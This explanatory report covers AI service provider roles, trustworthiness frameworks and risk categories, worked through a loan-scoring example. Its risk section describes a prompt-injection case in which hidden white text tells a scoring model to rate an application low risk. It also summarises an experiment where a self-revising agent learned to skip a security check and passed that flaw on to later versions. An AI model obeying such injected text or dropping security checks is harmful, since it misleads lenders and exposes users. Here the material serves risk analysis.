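# Trustworthiness requirements and risk preparedness for AI service providers

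## Who counts as an AI service provider, and what kinds of rules apply to one?

An AI service provider is a business that offers an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a service that runs on one, to other people or organisations. Some providers build the underlying AI themselves, while many rent it from another company. Their customers include banks that screen loan applications, employers that sort job candidates and individuals who want a letter drafted. These services can fail in ways customers do not easily notice, such as by underrating creditworthy borrowers or exposing private data. Governments and standards bodies therefore ask providers to prepare for what may go wrong and to make their services trustworthy, meaning that the services have the properties that justify relying on them for a stated use.

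The rules that apply to a firm depend on its place in the supply chain and the country where it sells. A firm can be fined for breaking some of them, while others are advice that it may decline at its own commercial risk.

### From a trained model to a loan decision

A credit-scoring firm, for example, rents a language model (a program that has learned to read and write from very large amounts of text) from the company that trained it, the model developer. The firm builds a service around the model that reads a loan application and returns a score, and sells it to a bank that handles 50,000 applications a year. The firm is the provider, and the bank, which uses the service in its own work, is the deployer.

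The *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2"* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, includes a flow chart of how an AI system is developed, provided and used. The developer collects and cleans data, then trains and tests a model. The developer then builds the model into a system and checks that the system works and how it may affect society. The provider connects the system to other software and trains it further if a particular use requires it. The provider then either hands the system over to the customer, who runs it with the provider's advice, or runs it for the customer, who only uses the service.

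In the loan example, the model developer may never have thought about lending. The scoring firm writes instructions telling the model what to look for, links it to the bank's application forms and decides how to turn its answers into a score. If the firm also runs the service, it can change the scorer without the bank doing anything. If the bank runs it, the bank's staff must notice when something breaks. A loan officer reads the score and accepts or refuses the application.

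The applicant at the end of this process may never learn that a model was involved. The Japanese ministries' full *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026) class such people as "non-business users", a group that includes those who suffer damage from an AI service without using it. The guidelines are not addressed to them, although much of the advice is for their benefit.

### The same firm under four sets of rules

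Lawmakers have cut this chain in different places.

| Jurisdiction | Roles | Who holds them in the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Provider; deployer | Model developer: provider of a general-purpose AI model. Scoring firm: provider of an AI system. Bank: deployer |
| Japan | AI developer; AI provider; AI business user | Model developer, scoring firm and bank, in that order |
| South Korea | AI developer; business that builds products or services on a developer's AI | Model developer: AI developer. Scoring firm: both roles. Bank: probably a "user", with no duties under the Act |
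| China | Generative AI service provider | Model developer or scoring firm, if what it offers counts as a generative AI service |

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines a provider most broadly. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and fit into many services), or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. The Act's term for the scoring firm's position is "downstream provider", meaning a provider that integrates its own or another company's model into a system.

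Whose name is on the product therefore matters more than who wrote the code. Suppose the bank hired contractors to build a scorer and used it in-house under the bank's name. Supplying a system for one's own use also counts as putting it into service, so the bank would be both provider and deployer. However, *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), an analysis of the Act's role definitions, points out that the Act's wording about having a system developed leaves open to interpretation how much control over outsourced work makes the client a provider.

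Japan's three roles closely match the flow chart. They depend on what a company does, so one company, or even one department, can hold several. The March 2026 revision made this more explicit. According to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026), a business that fine-tunes a model (trains a finished model further on its own examples) and also provides the resulting system is now both developer and provider. If the scoring firm fine-tunes its rented model on old loan files, the guidelines for developers would also apply to it.

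South Korea's AI Basic Act is harder to interpret from abroad, partly because translations differ. Two law firm summaries use different names for the Act's second role. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) calls it an "AI utilization business operator", while Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) calls it an "AI deployer". The latter can be confused with the EU term, but a Korean "deployer" offers AI products or services to others, whereas an EU deployer uses AI in its own work. Cooley warns that neither Korean role corresponds to an EU one.

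The scoring firm would probably hold both Korean roles even though it has not trained a model. CSET's English translation of the Act, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists loan assessment among the areas for high-impact AI, the Korean class of uses with special duties. According to Eichen's *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the ministry's guidance treats a company that builds a general-purpose model into a high-impact system as a developer. Shin & Kim give the example of a company that develops generative AI and offers loan screening, and so falls into four categories at once.

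The bank, by contrast, may have no duties under the Korean Act. The Act separates businesses in the AI industry from "users", who receive AI products or services, and Shin & Kim place users outside its scope. Park (2026) argues in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* that the ministry's rules treat downstream deployers as users, and that most of the protection therefore goes to customers like the bank. The loan applicant would be an "affected person", a separate term in the translation by NYCU, a university in Taiwan.

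China has no general AI law that defines a comparable set of roles. According to Park, its regulators have written separate rules for particular applications, including recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, since August 2023, generative AI services. A chatbot plainly falls under the generative AI rules, but it is less clear whether they cover a scorer that runs on a language model and shows the bank only a number.

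According to Asia Business Daily, the Korean government says an individual who makes an AI image generator as a hobby is not an AI operator, but becomes one if they keep using and updating it for commercial purposes.

### What happens to a firm that ignores a rule

**Laws** bind everyone they cover, and an authority can punish a breach. The AI Act applies directly in all EU member states, which set the penalties within the Act's limits. Penalties may include fines, warnings and other measures. Some duties in a law can take effect later than the law itself. The Act classes credit scoring as high-risk, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start of the main duties for such uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators made the change because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

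The Korean Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It provides for corrective orders and fines of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 US dollars, according to Park). A fine of that size is small for a company selling software to banks, and an order to change or suspend a service would probably do more harm to the company. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year. Shin & Kim describe it as covering both corrective orders and fines, but Eichen cautions that the ministry can still issue corrective orders during that period.

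**Government guidance** is official advice. Japan's ministries say they made their guidelines "non-binding soft law" because legislation lags behind the technology and detailed obligations might hold back innovation. A firm is not fined for disregarding the guidelines, but the ministries warn that it may lose business if society judges its efforts inadequate. It must still obey Japan's ordinary laws, including the one on personal information.

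Other guidance, such as the Korean ministry's guidelines, explains a statute. These guidelines are not binding, but the ministry that wrote them also enforces the Act. A provider that follows its own reading instead is relying on the ministry, or eventually a court, to accept it.

**Technical standards** are detailed specifications published by standards bodies for matters such as how to test a system or what to record about it. Following them is normally voluntary, but in the EU a harmonised standard carries a legal advantage. The Commission requests the standard from the European standards organisations. Once the Official Journal cites it, a provider that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume that the service meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The scoring firm could lawfully ignore such a standard, but would then have to show by other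 means that it meets the requirements. An international standard without that citation gives no such presumption.

**Codes of practice** are sets of commitments that companies can choose to sign. The AI Act provides for codes on general-purpose models and on marking AI-generated content. They give no presumption of conformity, and the 2026 regulation describes their legal effect as limited. But a model developer can show that it complies by relying on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. A developer that doesn't sign breaks no law, but has to show compliance in some other way.

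**A company's own policy** binds its staff, and a breach is mainly an internal matter unless the company has made promises to customers. The Japanese ministries advise providers to draw up service agreements and present their privacy policies, and expect business users to follow those agreements. If the scoring firm promises in its contract to tell the bank before changing the model, changing it without notice is a breach of contract in any of the four jurisdictions.

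Contracts can also make non-binding rules enforceable. A Japanese bank may refuse to buy from a firm that does not follow the ministries' guidelines, and may write the guidelines into the contract. The state still cannot punish the firm for not following them, but the bank can end the contract or claim damages.

### Hazard, likelihood, severity, control, residual risk

Most of these documents share a small set of terms because they call for firms to match their effort to the risk. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The Japanese guidelines use nearly the same idea.

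A *hazard* is something that could cause harm. The loan scorer might mark down people whose income comes from several part-time jobs, because the model treats irregular income as unreliable. *Likelihood* is how often harm follows. Suppose the hazard leads the bank to wrongly refuse 1 in 100 applications. With 50,000 applications a year, that makes 500 wrongful refusals. *Severity* is how bad each one is. Refusing someone a mortgage is more severe than refusing them a small overdraft, because they may lose a house rather than just be annoyed.

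A *control* is a concrete measure that lowers the risk. The bank could have loan officers reread every refusal before the letter goes out. If the officers correct 300 of the 500 errors, the remaining 200 are the *residual risk*, the risk left after the controls are applied. Other controls reduce severity instead. For example, the bank might use the scorer for overdrafts but not for mortgages, which prevents its most serious mistakes without changing the error rate for overdrafts.

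Controls can also be less effective in practice than they were designed to be. The Japanese ministries warn that people tend to trust automated systems too much. A loan officer with a long queue and a confident-looking score may correct 50 errors rather than 300. The bank will know the true figure only if someone checks a sample of the officers' decisions.

A single total also does not fully describe a risk. Five hundred wrongful refusals scattered at random among applicants are a quality problem, but at the same error rate they may be unlawful discrimination if they fall mostly on one ethnic group. The total can differ between the provider and its customers too. If the firm sells the same scorer to ten banks of this size, it is answerable for a fault that produces 5,000 wrongful refusals before review, while each bank sees only its own 500.

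The ministries warn that too many control measures can cancel the benefits of AI. For example, a bank that reread all 50,000 applications from scratch would have little reason to buy a scoring system. The ministries describe the aim of AI governance as keeping risks at a level acceptable to stakeholders. The bank and the scoring firm might accept 200 wrongful refusals a year without asking the applicants, who are also stakeholders.

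## What makes an AI service trustworthy?

A loan officer who accepts a confident-looking score without checking it trusts the scoring service. Whether the service deserves that trust depends on how often the score is wrong, which applicants the errors affect, and whether anyone would notice. Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is what would justify it. Kara, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich, calls trustworthiness a normative property, which a service has by meeting certain criteria, regardless of how people feel about it.

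Trust and trustworthiness can exist without each other. Hasselbalch and Søe, writing for the think tank DataEthics, note that people trusted Google's DeepMind with their health data and Facebook with their personal data. They argue that a company's business model or security may not entitle it to such trust. Conversely, a bank can buy a well-tested scoring system that its officers then ignore. Some distrust is reasonable even when the evidence is good. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, point out that groups that have historically suffered discrimination may have reason to doubt assurances that most people accept.

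Governments care about both trust and trustworthiness because people avoid technology they do not trust. According to Laux and colleagues, the European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI named lack of trust as a main obstacle to wider use. But a provider can raise trust through advertising without changing its product. Requirements for providers therefore have to concern trustworthiness, and each framework needs to describe what it consists of.

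### Five accounts compared

*Overview of trustworthiness in artificial intelligence* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders include anyone whom a decision affects, so if a bank uses an AI service to score loan applicants, the applicants' expectations count as well as the bank's. Even an excellent scoring service does not meet the definition if its provider keeps no records from which an outsider could check its error rates.

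The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) set three conditions: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social environment. An expert group appointed by the Commission published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and finished the guidelines in April 2019. The group derived seven requirements from four ethical principles, which are respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (people can find out how a system reaches its results). The EU AI Act's *Recital 27* lists the seven requirements as non-binding principles.

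*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of a risk management framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is now revising, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It treats validity and reliability as the base for the others, since a credit-scoring system that predicts repayment no better than chance is useless however secure it is. The chapter also treats accountability and transparency as relevant to all the others, because outsiders can hardly tell whether an opaque system is fair or secure.

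The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The Japanese ministries have ten "common guiding principles", which apply to developers, providers and business users. The table shows where each account places each property.

| Property | EU expert group | NIST | ISO/IEC (examples only) | OECD | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable performance | Technical robustness and safety | Valid and reliable | Reliability, resilience | Robustness, security and safety | Part of safety |
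| Safety | Technical robustness and safety | Safe | Safety | Robustness, security and safety | Safety |
| Security | Technical robustness and safety | Secure and resilient | Security, integrity | Robustness, security and safety | Ensuring security |
| Privacy | Privacy and data governance | Privacy-enhanced | Privacy | Part of human rights and democratic values | Privacy protection |
| Transparency | Transparency | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Transparency | Transparency and explainability | Transparency |
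| Accountability | Accountability | Accountable and transparent | Accountability | Accountability | Accountability |
| Fairness | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fair, with harmful bias managed | Not listed | Part of human rights and democratic values | Fairness |
| Human oversight | Human agency and oversight | A means to safety and reliability | Not listed | Part of human rights and democratic values | Part of fairness |
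| Society and environment | Societal and environmental well-being | Environmental harm, under safety | Not listed | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being | Human-centric; sustainability is a background value |
| Market and skills | None | None | None | None | Education and literacy; fair competition; innovation |

All five documents cover reliable performance, safety, security, privacy, transparency and accountability. Their agreement is less significant because the drafters read one another's work. The Japanese ministries name the EU guidelines, the OECD recommendation and NIST's framework among their sources.

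The lists differ mostly because the documents had different purposes. ISO/IEC's examples, which also include availability, authenticity and usability, would suit a payroll program as well as a loan scorer. They omit fairness, although the same document elsewhere treats bias as a weakness of AI systems. The EU group started from ethical principles, including human autonomy, so it made human oversight a separate requirement. NIST started from the risks that an organisation manages, and it treats human intervention as one of several ways to keep a system safe. A bank that stopped its officers from rereading loan refusals would plainly fall short of the EU list, but under NIST's it could argue that another safeguard serves the same purpose.

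Environmental effects and fair competition have more to do with an industry than with the quality of a service. Two credit-scoring services may give identical results while one uses ten times the electricity, and no applicant would notice. Japan's principle on competition aims for a market in which new AI businesses can start, which fits the guidelines' aim of promoting innovation as well as reducing risk. The ministries class it among the goals firms should pursue in cooperation with society. A provider could violate it even with a faultless service, for instance by making it hard for banks to switch to a rival.

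### One model, two services

Suppose the language model behind the loan scorer also runs a service that drafts letters. An odd sentence in a letter takes the user a minute to fix, while the same unreliability in a loan decision may keep an applicant from buying a house. The same model also needs a great deal of testing for discrimination in the loan scorer but little in the letter service.

NIST and ISO/IEC define trustworthiness in relation to a particular use. Following ISO, NIST treats validation as showing, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A developer that has never considered lending cannot supply that evidence for a model used in lending. ISO/IEC say the relevant characteristics vary with the sector, product and data, and they apply the term "trustworthiness" to services and organisations as well as products.

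Some uses require properties that would be pointless elsewhere. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile*, a NIST concept note (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), lists the special needs of systems such as power grids, including fail-safe operation and deterministic behaviour, where the same input always gives the same output. Deterministic behaviour would not suit someone who asks for three different versions of a letter.

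Trustworthiness also depends on how people use and oversee the service. A bank's scoring system that does little harm while officers reread its refusals may do much more once they stop. A provider can therefore vouch for its service only for a stated use under stated conditions, which makes general-purpose AI hard to assess. Responsible AI UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the difficulty of certifying it as an emerging challenge for the field. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of ChatGPT, whose technical function is to produce text from prompts but which people also use as a therapist or as a stern reviewer of scientific papers. Each role carries its own dangers. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of work at two leading AI ethics conferences, find that researchers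 often concentrate on technical attributes such as accuracy and neglect the social setting.

### When requirements conflict

Protecting applicants' privacy can make it harder to test an AI service for bias. A firm that scores loan applicants may want to know whether its wrongful refusals fall mostly on one ethnic group. If it doesn't ask applicants their ethnicity, it protects their privacy but lacks the data to run the test. It could add the question, but many applicants would wonder why a lender wants to know. It could use software to guess ethnicity from names and addresses, but NIST lists inferring private information among the new privacy risks that AI creates. It could also test the scorer on volunteers, but they may not resemble the other applicants.

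Techniques that protect individuals' privacy can make discrimination against small groups harder to detect. Suppose 400 of the bank's 50,000 applicants belong to a minority. At the overall error rate of 1 in 100, the scorer would wrongly refuse 4 of them. If it were twice as bad for this group, it would wrongly refuse 8. Now suppose the firm protects individuals by adding a random number between −5 and +5 to each count before its analysts see it. A true 8 can then appear as 3 and a true 4 as 9, so the analysts could easily miss discrimination or find some that does not exist.

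NIST leaves the choice to the organisation. In its view, analysis can reveal a trade-off but not settle it, because the answer depends on the values at stake in the context. The organisation should make the choice transparently and be able to justify it. The scoring firm, for example, would record why it collected data on ethnicity, from how many people and for how long.

Laux and colleagues report that the EU expert group's guidelines treat some rights, such as human dignity, as beyond any balancing, and that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form where no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Testing a loan scorer for bias is unlikely to raise either problem. Article 10 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, addresses the conflict between privacy and bias testing. It permits providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary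 to detect and correct bias, and requires them to delete the data afterwards.

The Japanese ministries advise providers to go beyond obeying the law and fit their privacy measures to the social context and people's legitimate expectations. The OECD puts privacy and fairness in one principle without ranking them. ISO/IEC's definition does not rank them either, and applicants may well expect both.

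A less accurate system can lead to fewer wrong decisions if people can understand its reasons and correct its errors. Suppose a bank uses a language model to score loan applicants, and it wrongly refuses 500 a year. A simple scorecard that gives points for income and years in a job would wrongly refuse 650. But bank officers can see why the scorecard refused someone, and may notice that a clerk mistyped the salary. They can't follow the model's reasons. If they correct 300 of the scorecard's errors and only 50 of the model's, 350 wrongful refusals remain with the scorecard and 450 with the model.

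Some other figures would give the opposite result, so the firm has to measure both the errors in its own tests and those that remain after the bank's review. NIST likewise recommends that measures of accuracy account for how people and AI work together. It gives the same advice on the conflict itself as on privacy, which is to decide in context and be ready to justify the decision.

The EU guidelines acknowledge this trade-off and make the answer depend on the stakes. People should be able to demand a suitable explanation when a system significantly affects their lives, as a mortgage refusal surely does. The OECD calls for information that suits the context. The Japanese ministries expect providers to give information to a reasonable extent, as far as necessary and technically possible. That wording favors the scoring firm, which could argue that nobody can fully explain a large language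 model. For ISO/IEC, the decisive point would be whether someone can verify that the scorer meets expectations. Error records might show this without any explanation of individual decisions.

### Whether only people can be trustworthy

Philosophers often separate trust from reliance. People rely on a shelf to hold their books and trust a friend to keep a promise, and only the friend can betray them. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) traces the objection to "trustworthy AI" back to this tradition. It also warns that, in practice, the phrase shifts responsibility onto something that cannot bear it. For example, a bank might tell a refused applicant that "the system" made a mistake, without anyone accepting the blame.

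Ordinary speech does not settle whether an AI service can be trusted or only relied on, because people use the two terms loosely. *Keep Trusting* observes that people will happily say they trust their scales and rely on their cardiologist. Hasselbalch and Søe hold that trustworthiness requires competence and commitment, and that people might delegate it to technology. It is easy enough to call a loan scorer competent, but harder to call it committed, because it cannot promise anything.

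Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, ties trustworthiness to the capabilities a system must maintain to work correctly in its context. The 2026 paper adds the philosopher Katherine Hawley's account of commitment, in which trusting someone means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. Ferrario proposes documents called "contracts" for AI systems, each describing one commitment and how far the system will meet it in its intended use.

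However, a firm has to write those documents, so the commitments belong to the firm. The objection therefore makes little practical difference. A strict philosopher can call the scorer reliable and reserve "trustworthy" for the company that sells it, and ISO/IEC's definition already allows for trustworthy organisations. The warning about responsibility still holds, and a provider addresses it by stating who is responsible for the scorer's errors.

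### Whether the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk

Laux and colleagues criticise the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act for treating a system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. The proposal banned practices with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of high-risk systems to be "acceptable". The developer would mostly judge what is acceptable, although it has a commercial interest in the answer, and citizens may see the risks quite differently from experts. Laux and colleagues also object to relying on a single threshold applied before a product reaches the market. In their view, the provider and the institution using the system have to maintain trustworthiness over time through repeated controls, communication and accountability.

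The loan example supports the complaint about who decides. Applicants have no say in the 200 wrongful refusals a year that remain after review, and they might well object if they learned that 150 of those refusals came from one district.

The complaint about timing is weaker, because providers must monitor high-risk systems after sale and check that they still comply, so compliance is not judged only once. Legislators also added a right to an explanation for people subject to certain high-risk decisions. But the adopted Act still largely leaves providers to judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The article's review of research on trust also covers only AI in public institutions, where citizens often cannot go elsewhere. A loan applicant, by contrast, can try another bank, though this helps little if the other banks use the same scoring system.

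Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, read the Act more favourably. They treat risk as the basis for proxies, which stand in for trustworthiness that most people cannot inspect. High-risk systems carry the CE marking, which indicates conformity with the Act, and human regulators oversee the process behind it. Applicants cannot audit a language model, so they have to rely on some proxy. But the marking shows only that a system meets the Act's requirements, not that applicants would agree to its error rate.

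### Whether the lists are too vague to violate

A critic could object that it would be hard to prove the scoring firm had violated "fairness". NIST acknowledges that ideas of fairness differ between cultures and applications, and it leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to human judgement. ISO/IEC exclude levels of trustworthiness from the scope of their document. The Japanese ministries advise firms to "attempt to eliminate" unfair bias, so a firm that tries and fails has still followed the advice. A scorer that wrongly refuses 1 in 100 applicants in every group and another that wrongly refuses 5 in 100 in one group could both be called "fair".

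The objection succeeds against a list on its own. Defenders of the list can reply that it only names the subjects on which a provider must make commitments, and that those commitments supply what the list lacks. For example, one of Ferrario's contracts for the loan scorer might state that the scorer wrongly refuses no more than 1 in 100 applicants in any age or ethnic group, in a sample that the firm checks every quarter. If the firm breaks that commitment, an outsider with the records can prove it.

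The weakness of this approach is that a contract's value depends on who writes it. Ferrario accepts that no standard template exists and that the designer chooses the measures and their weights. The argument is also conceptual and was not tested with real providers. Contracts make it possible to prove violations, but unless customers, applicants or a regulator have some say in the thresholds, a firm could promise a lenient one, such as 5 in 100, and never miss it.

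### When the provider updates the service

A provider may change its service so many times after an assessment that the results no longer describe it. Ferrario gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak hits older people hardest, so the provider retrains the model overnight on new hospital data for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce age disparities and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider, which has licensed the system to twelve institutions, insists that it is still the same system. Clinicians find the explanations useless and want a full reassessment.

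Under the AI Act, a system counts as new and needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the scoring firm retrains its model every month within limits that the original assessment covered, it still has the same system. If it switches to another company's model without having planned to, and the change may affect compliance, it probably has a new one. Firms therefore have a reason to describe their future changes broadly. Ferrario expects some firms to exploit the vagueness, and considers it unrealistic to foresee every change, especially in generative AI services.

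By Ferrario's criterion, a system remains the same one if its function, commitments and level of trustworthiness stay the same. The hospital therefore has a new system unless the original contracts provided for the changes. To stop every small dip from triggering a reassessment, Ferrario would combine the measures into one rating with a few broad levels, like the stars in a car safety rating, and count only moves between levels.

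Combining the properties can let strength in one hide weakness in another. NIST holds that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, but a scorer that became more accurate overall and much worse for one ethnic group might stay on the same step. A separate minimum for each property would catch this. Read strictly, the criterion also treats a scorer that has climbed a step as a new system, so the firm would face another assessment even though the service has improved.

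An update to an AI service is good reason to want fresh evidence that it is trustworthy. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys AI systems that revise themselves and even the procedure they use to do it. It cites research in which harmless-looking further training weakened a model's safety. It also describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who planted misleading tasks in the benchmark that guided a self-revising agent. The agent acquired a standing instruction to skip a security check of websites' identities. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A loan scorer retrained monthly is much simpler, but a fault could also pass from version to version if its provider tests only for accuracy.

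The same question arises when several copies of a system are in use at the same time. For example, one of the ten banks might discover that the scorer underrates people with several part-time jobs, while the other nine use it under different brand names and with different forms. According to Ferrario, the Act has no criterion for when two stand-alone high-risk systems count as the same, so authorities lack a firm basis for deciding whether evidence or a correction at one bank extends to the rest. EU rules on medical devices have a similar criterion, which lets a manufacturer use clinical data from another device if it can show that the two are technically, biologically and clinically equivalent.

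Ferrario's proposed test for copies is again strict, requiring the same purpose, commitments and current level of trustworthiness. This is appropriate when a firm wants to reuse favourable test results, because the firm should have to show that the copies match. The test works badly for a recall, however. If one bank had stopped rereading refusals, its system would be less trustworthy than the other nine and would not count as "the same", so the recall would leave it out even though its applicants would need the correction most.

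## Which risks must a provider plan for?

An AI service can go wrong because of its model and data, the software around the model, the people who use it, or the companies that supply it. A provider that tests only the model will miss risks from the other three sources. A loan-scoring service could pass every accuracy test and still leak applicants' payslips, or stop working because the model's developer has closed.

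### Faults in the model and its data

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from patterns in its training text. The generative AI profile of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) explains that this can produce false or contradictory statements as well as accurate ones. NIST calls these errors confabulations, though most people call them hallucinations. They mislead people because they sound as confident as the true statements. If the loan scorer summarises each application, it might mention a missed payment that appears nowhere in the file, and a busy loan officer would have little reason to check.

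The Japanese ministries describe a case in which someone who had appeared on television sued an AI company for defamation. The company's service had spread a false report that this person was being sued for embezzlement, and had produced a fake complaint.

A model can also learn a real but unfair pattern from its data. The ministries cite an IT company whose recruitment system learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and came to favour men. The company tried to correct the system but gave it up because the changes would have led to other discrimination. Similarly, a loan-scoring model trained on a bank's past decisions could learn the prejudices of the loan officers who made them.

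### Holes in the service around the model

A language model usually receives the provider's instructions and the customer's documents as one stream of text, so it may follow a sentence in a document as if the provider had written it. For example, a loan applicant could add a line in white text on a white page telling the model to rate the application as low risk, and the loan officer would not see it. Shelby (2026) warns in *The AI Resilience Gap* that this kind of attack, known as prompt injection, becomes a safety problem when the system can also take actions.

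Personal data can leak through ordinary use as well as through attacks. Many services look up documents and add them to the model's input. If the lookup ignores who is asking, a loan officer's question about one applicant could retrieve details from another's file. The Japanese ministries also report that employees have pasted confidential source code into public chatbots. They expect leaks to become more serious as services handle photographs of faces and recordings of voices.

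### What people do with the service

NIST observes that many risks of generative AI originate in human behaviour. Some of this behaviour is malicious. The Japanese ministries describe a case in which a woman received a call in an artificial voice that sounded like her daughter's, followed by a million-dollar ransom demand for a kidnapping that had not happened. The provider of a voice service has to expect that some customers will misuse it in this way, which can happen even when the software works as designed.

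Other users mean no harm but rely on the service too much. A US lawyer filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. The ministries now distinguish between users who let AI make their decisions and users who depend on it emotionally. They mention a user who died by suicide after following a chatbot's advice.

People also use services for purposes the provider did not intend. Someone might ask the letter-drafting service whether to contest a dismissal. The ministries warn that an AI service answering legal or medical questions may break laws that reserve such work for licensed professionals.

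### Faults that arrive from suppliers

The scoring firm rents its model, so it can't inspect the training data and may not learn of every change. A firm that downloads a free model instead could get one that someone has maliciously altered. NIST's profile includes a risk of this kind, which covers components that a provider cannot trace and suppliers it has not properly vetted.

### How the official lists differ

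The Japanese ministries' *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists 21 example risks, and NIST's profile defines 12. The table below sorts both lists by where each risk arises.

| Where the risk arises | Japan, version 1.2 | NIST generative AI profile |
|---|---|---|
| Model and data | Incorrect outputs; biased and inconsistent outputs; unexplained decisions; discriminatory outputs; reproduction of biases | Confabulation; harmful bias or homogenization |
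| Service | Attacks such as data poisoning; improper use of personal information; leaks of confidential information | Data privacy; information security |
| Use | Excessive dependence; misuse; accidents; disinformation; infringement of professional qualifications | Human-AI configuration, including over-reliance; dangerous, violent or hateful content; obscene or abusive content; information integrity; help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
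| Suppliers | None | Value chain and component integration |
| Wider effects | Financial loss; unemployment; harm to democracy; infringement of intellectual property; filter bubbles; loss of diversity; concentration of data and profits; energy use | Environmental impacts; intellectual property |

The Japanese list is broader because it includes effects on society that no single provider can prevent. The ministries acknowledge this and add that the table is only an example and includes hypothetical cases. A scoring firm, for example, can do a great deal about leaks but little about national unemployment.

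The ministries divide their list into technical risks, which mainly concern AI systems, and societal risks, which existed before AI but which AI may cause or amplify. In March 2026 they moved "discriminatory outputs" from the technical risks to the societal risks, but left "biased outputs" among the technical risks. Their *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和７年度更新内容* (2026), an account of the year's changes, explains that they made the move because technical characteristics alone do not determine whether an output is discriminatory, which takes a legal and ethical judgement.

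Suppose the loan scorer wrongly refuses 5 in 100 applicants from one district and 1 in 100 elsewhere. An engineer can measure that gap, but needs a lawyer to say whether it is unlawful. Under the new arrangement, engineers may treat discrimination as someone else's problem. They shouldn't, because the ministries' table lists the same fairness measures under both headings. For providers, these measures involve paying attention to bias in the data and in how they put the service together.

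NIST suggests a different grouping that puts harmful bias among the technical risks, but it has the same difficulty. Calling a gap between groups a harm requires a baseline for comparison, and people disagree about which to use. NIST therefore chose examples in which someone ends up worse off than they would have been without any AI system. By that test, the district's applicants suffer a clear harm only if the bank's officers would have treated them better without the scorer.

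NIST's list also reflects concerns from July 2024. It left out speculative risks of more advanced systems, and none of its 12 definitions mentions AI that acts on its own. It cited research finding that language models gave little more help with weapons than a search engine, but that finding applied only to the models of that time. The weapons risk mainly concerns developers of the most capable models. NIST has since planned a critical infrastructure profile, which is guidance for operators, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page.

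*Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) compares several more lists of risks compiled by researchers. One of them, the AI Risk Repository, sorts each risk by subject, such as privacy or misinformation, and by cause, meaning whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred. Sorting by cause is useful to a provider because a leak caused by a thief needs different controls from the same leak caused by a careless employee.

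### Quality that falls without an error message

An AI service can keep answering on time and in the right format while its answers get worse. Shelby calls this silent degradation. Ordinary software, by contrast, often fails visibly, with a blank screen or an error message. Silent degradation can happen when the service receives a new kind of case or a supplier changes the underlying model.

Shelby gives the example of a credit model whose owner starts lending to a new group of customers. Suppose the model wrongly refuses 1 in 100 applicants with regular jobs and 5 in 100 with several part-time jobs. At first, all 50,000 applicants a year have regular jobs, so it wrongly refuses 500. The bank then advertises to part-time workers, who come to make up 40 per cent of the 50,000. The model now wrongly refuses 300 people with regular jobs and 1,000 part-time workers, or 1,300 in total. The software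 has not changed, and the monitoring screen shows that the service was available all year.

The problem is harder to see in lending because a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Mistaken approvals show up as missed payments, but often only months later. Shelby recommends monitoring the mix of incoming cases and the accuracy of the results, and deciding in advance how bad they must get before the firm treats the service as having failed.

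Shelby also claims that AI makes this half-working state "the normal case rather than the exception". The mechanism is plausible, but the credit example is hypothetical and does not show how often real services decline in this way.

### Different answers to the same request

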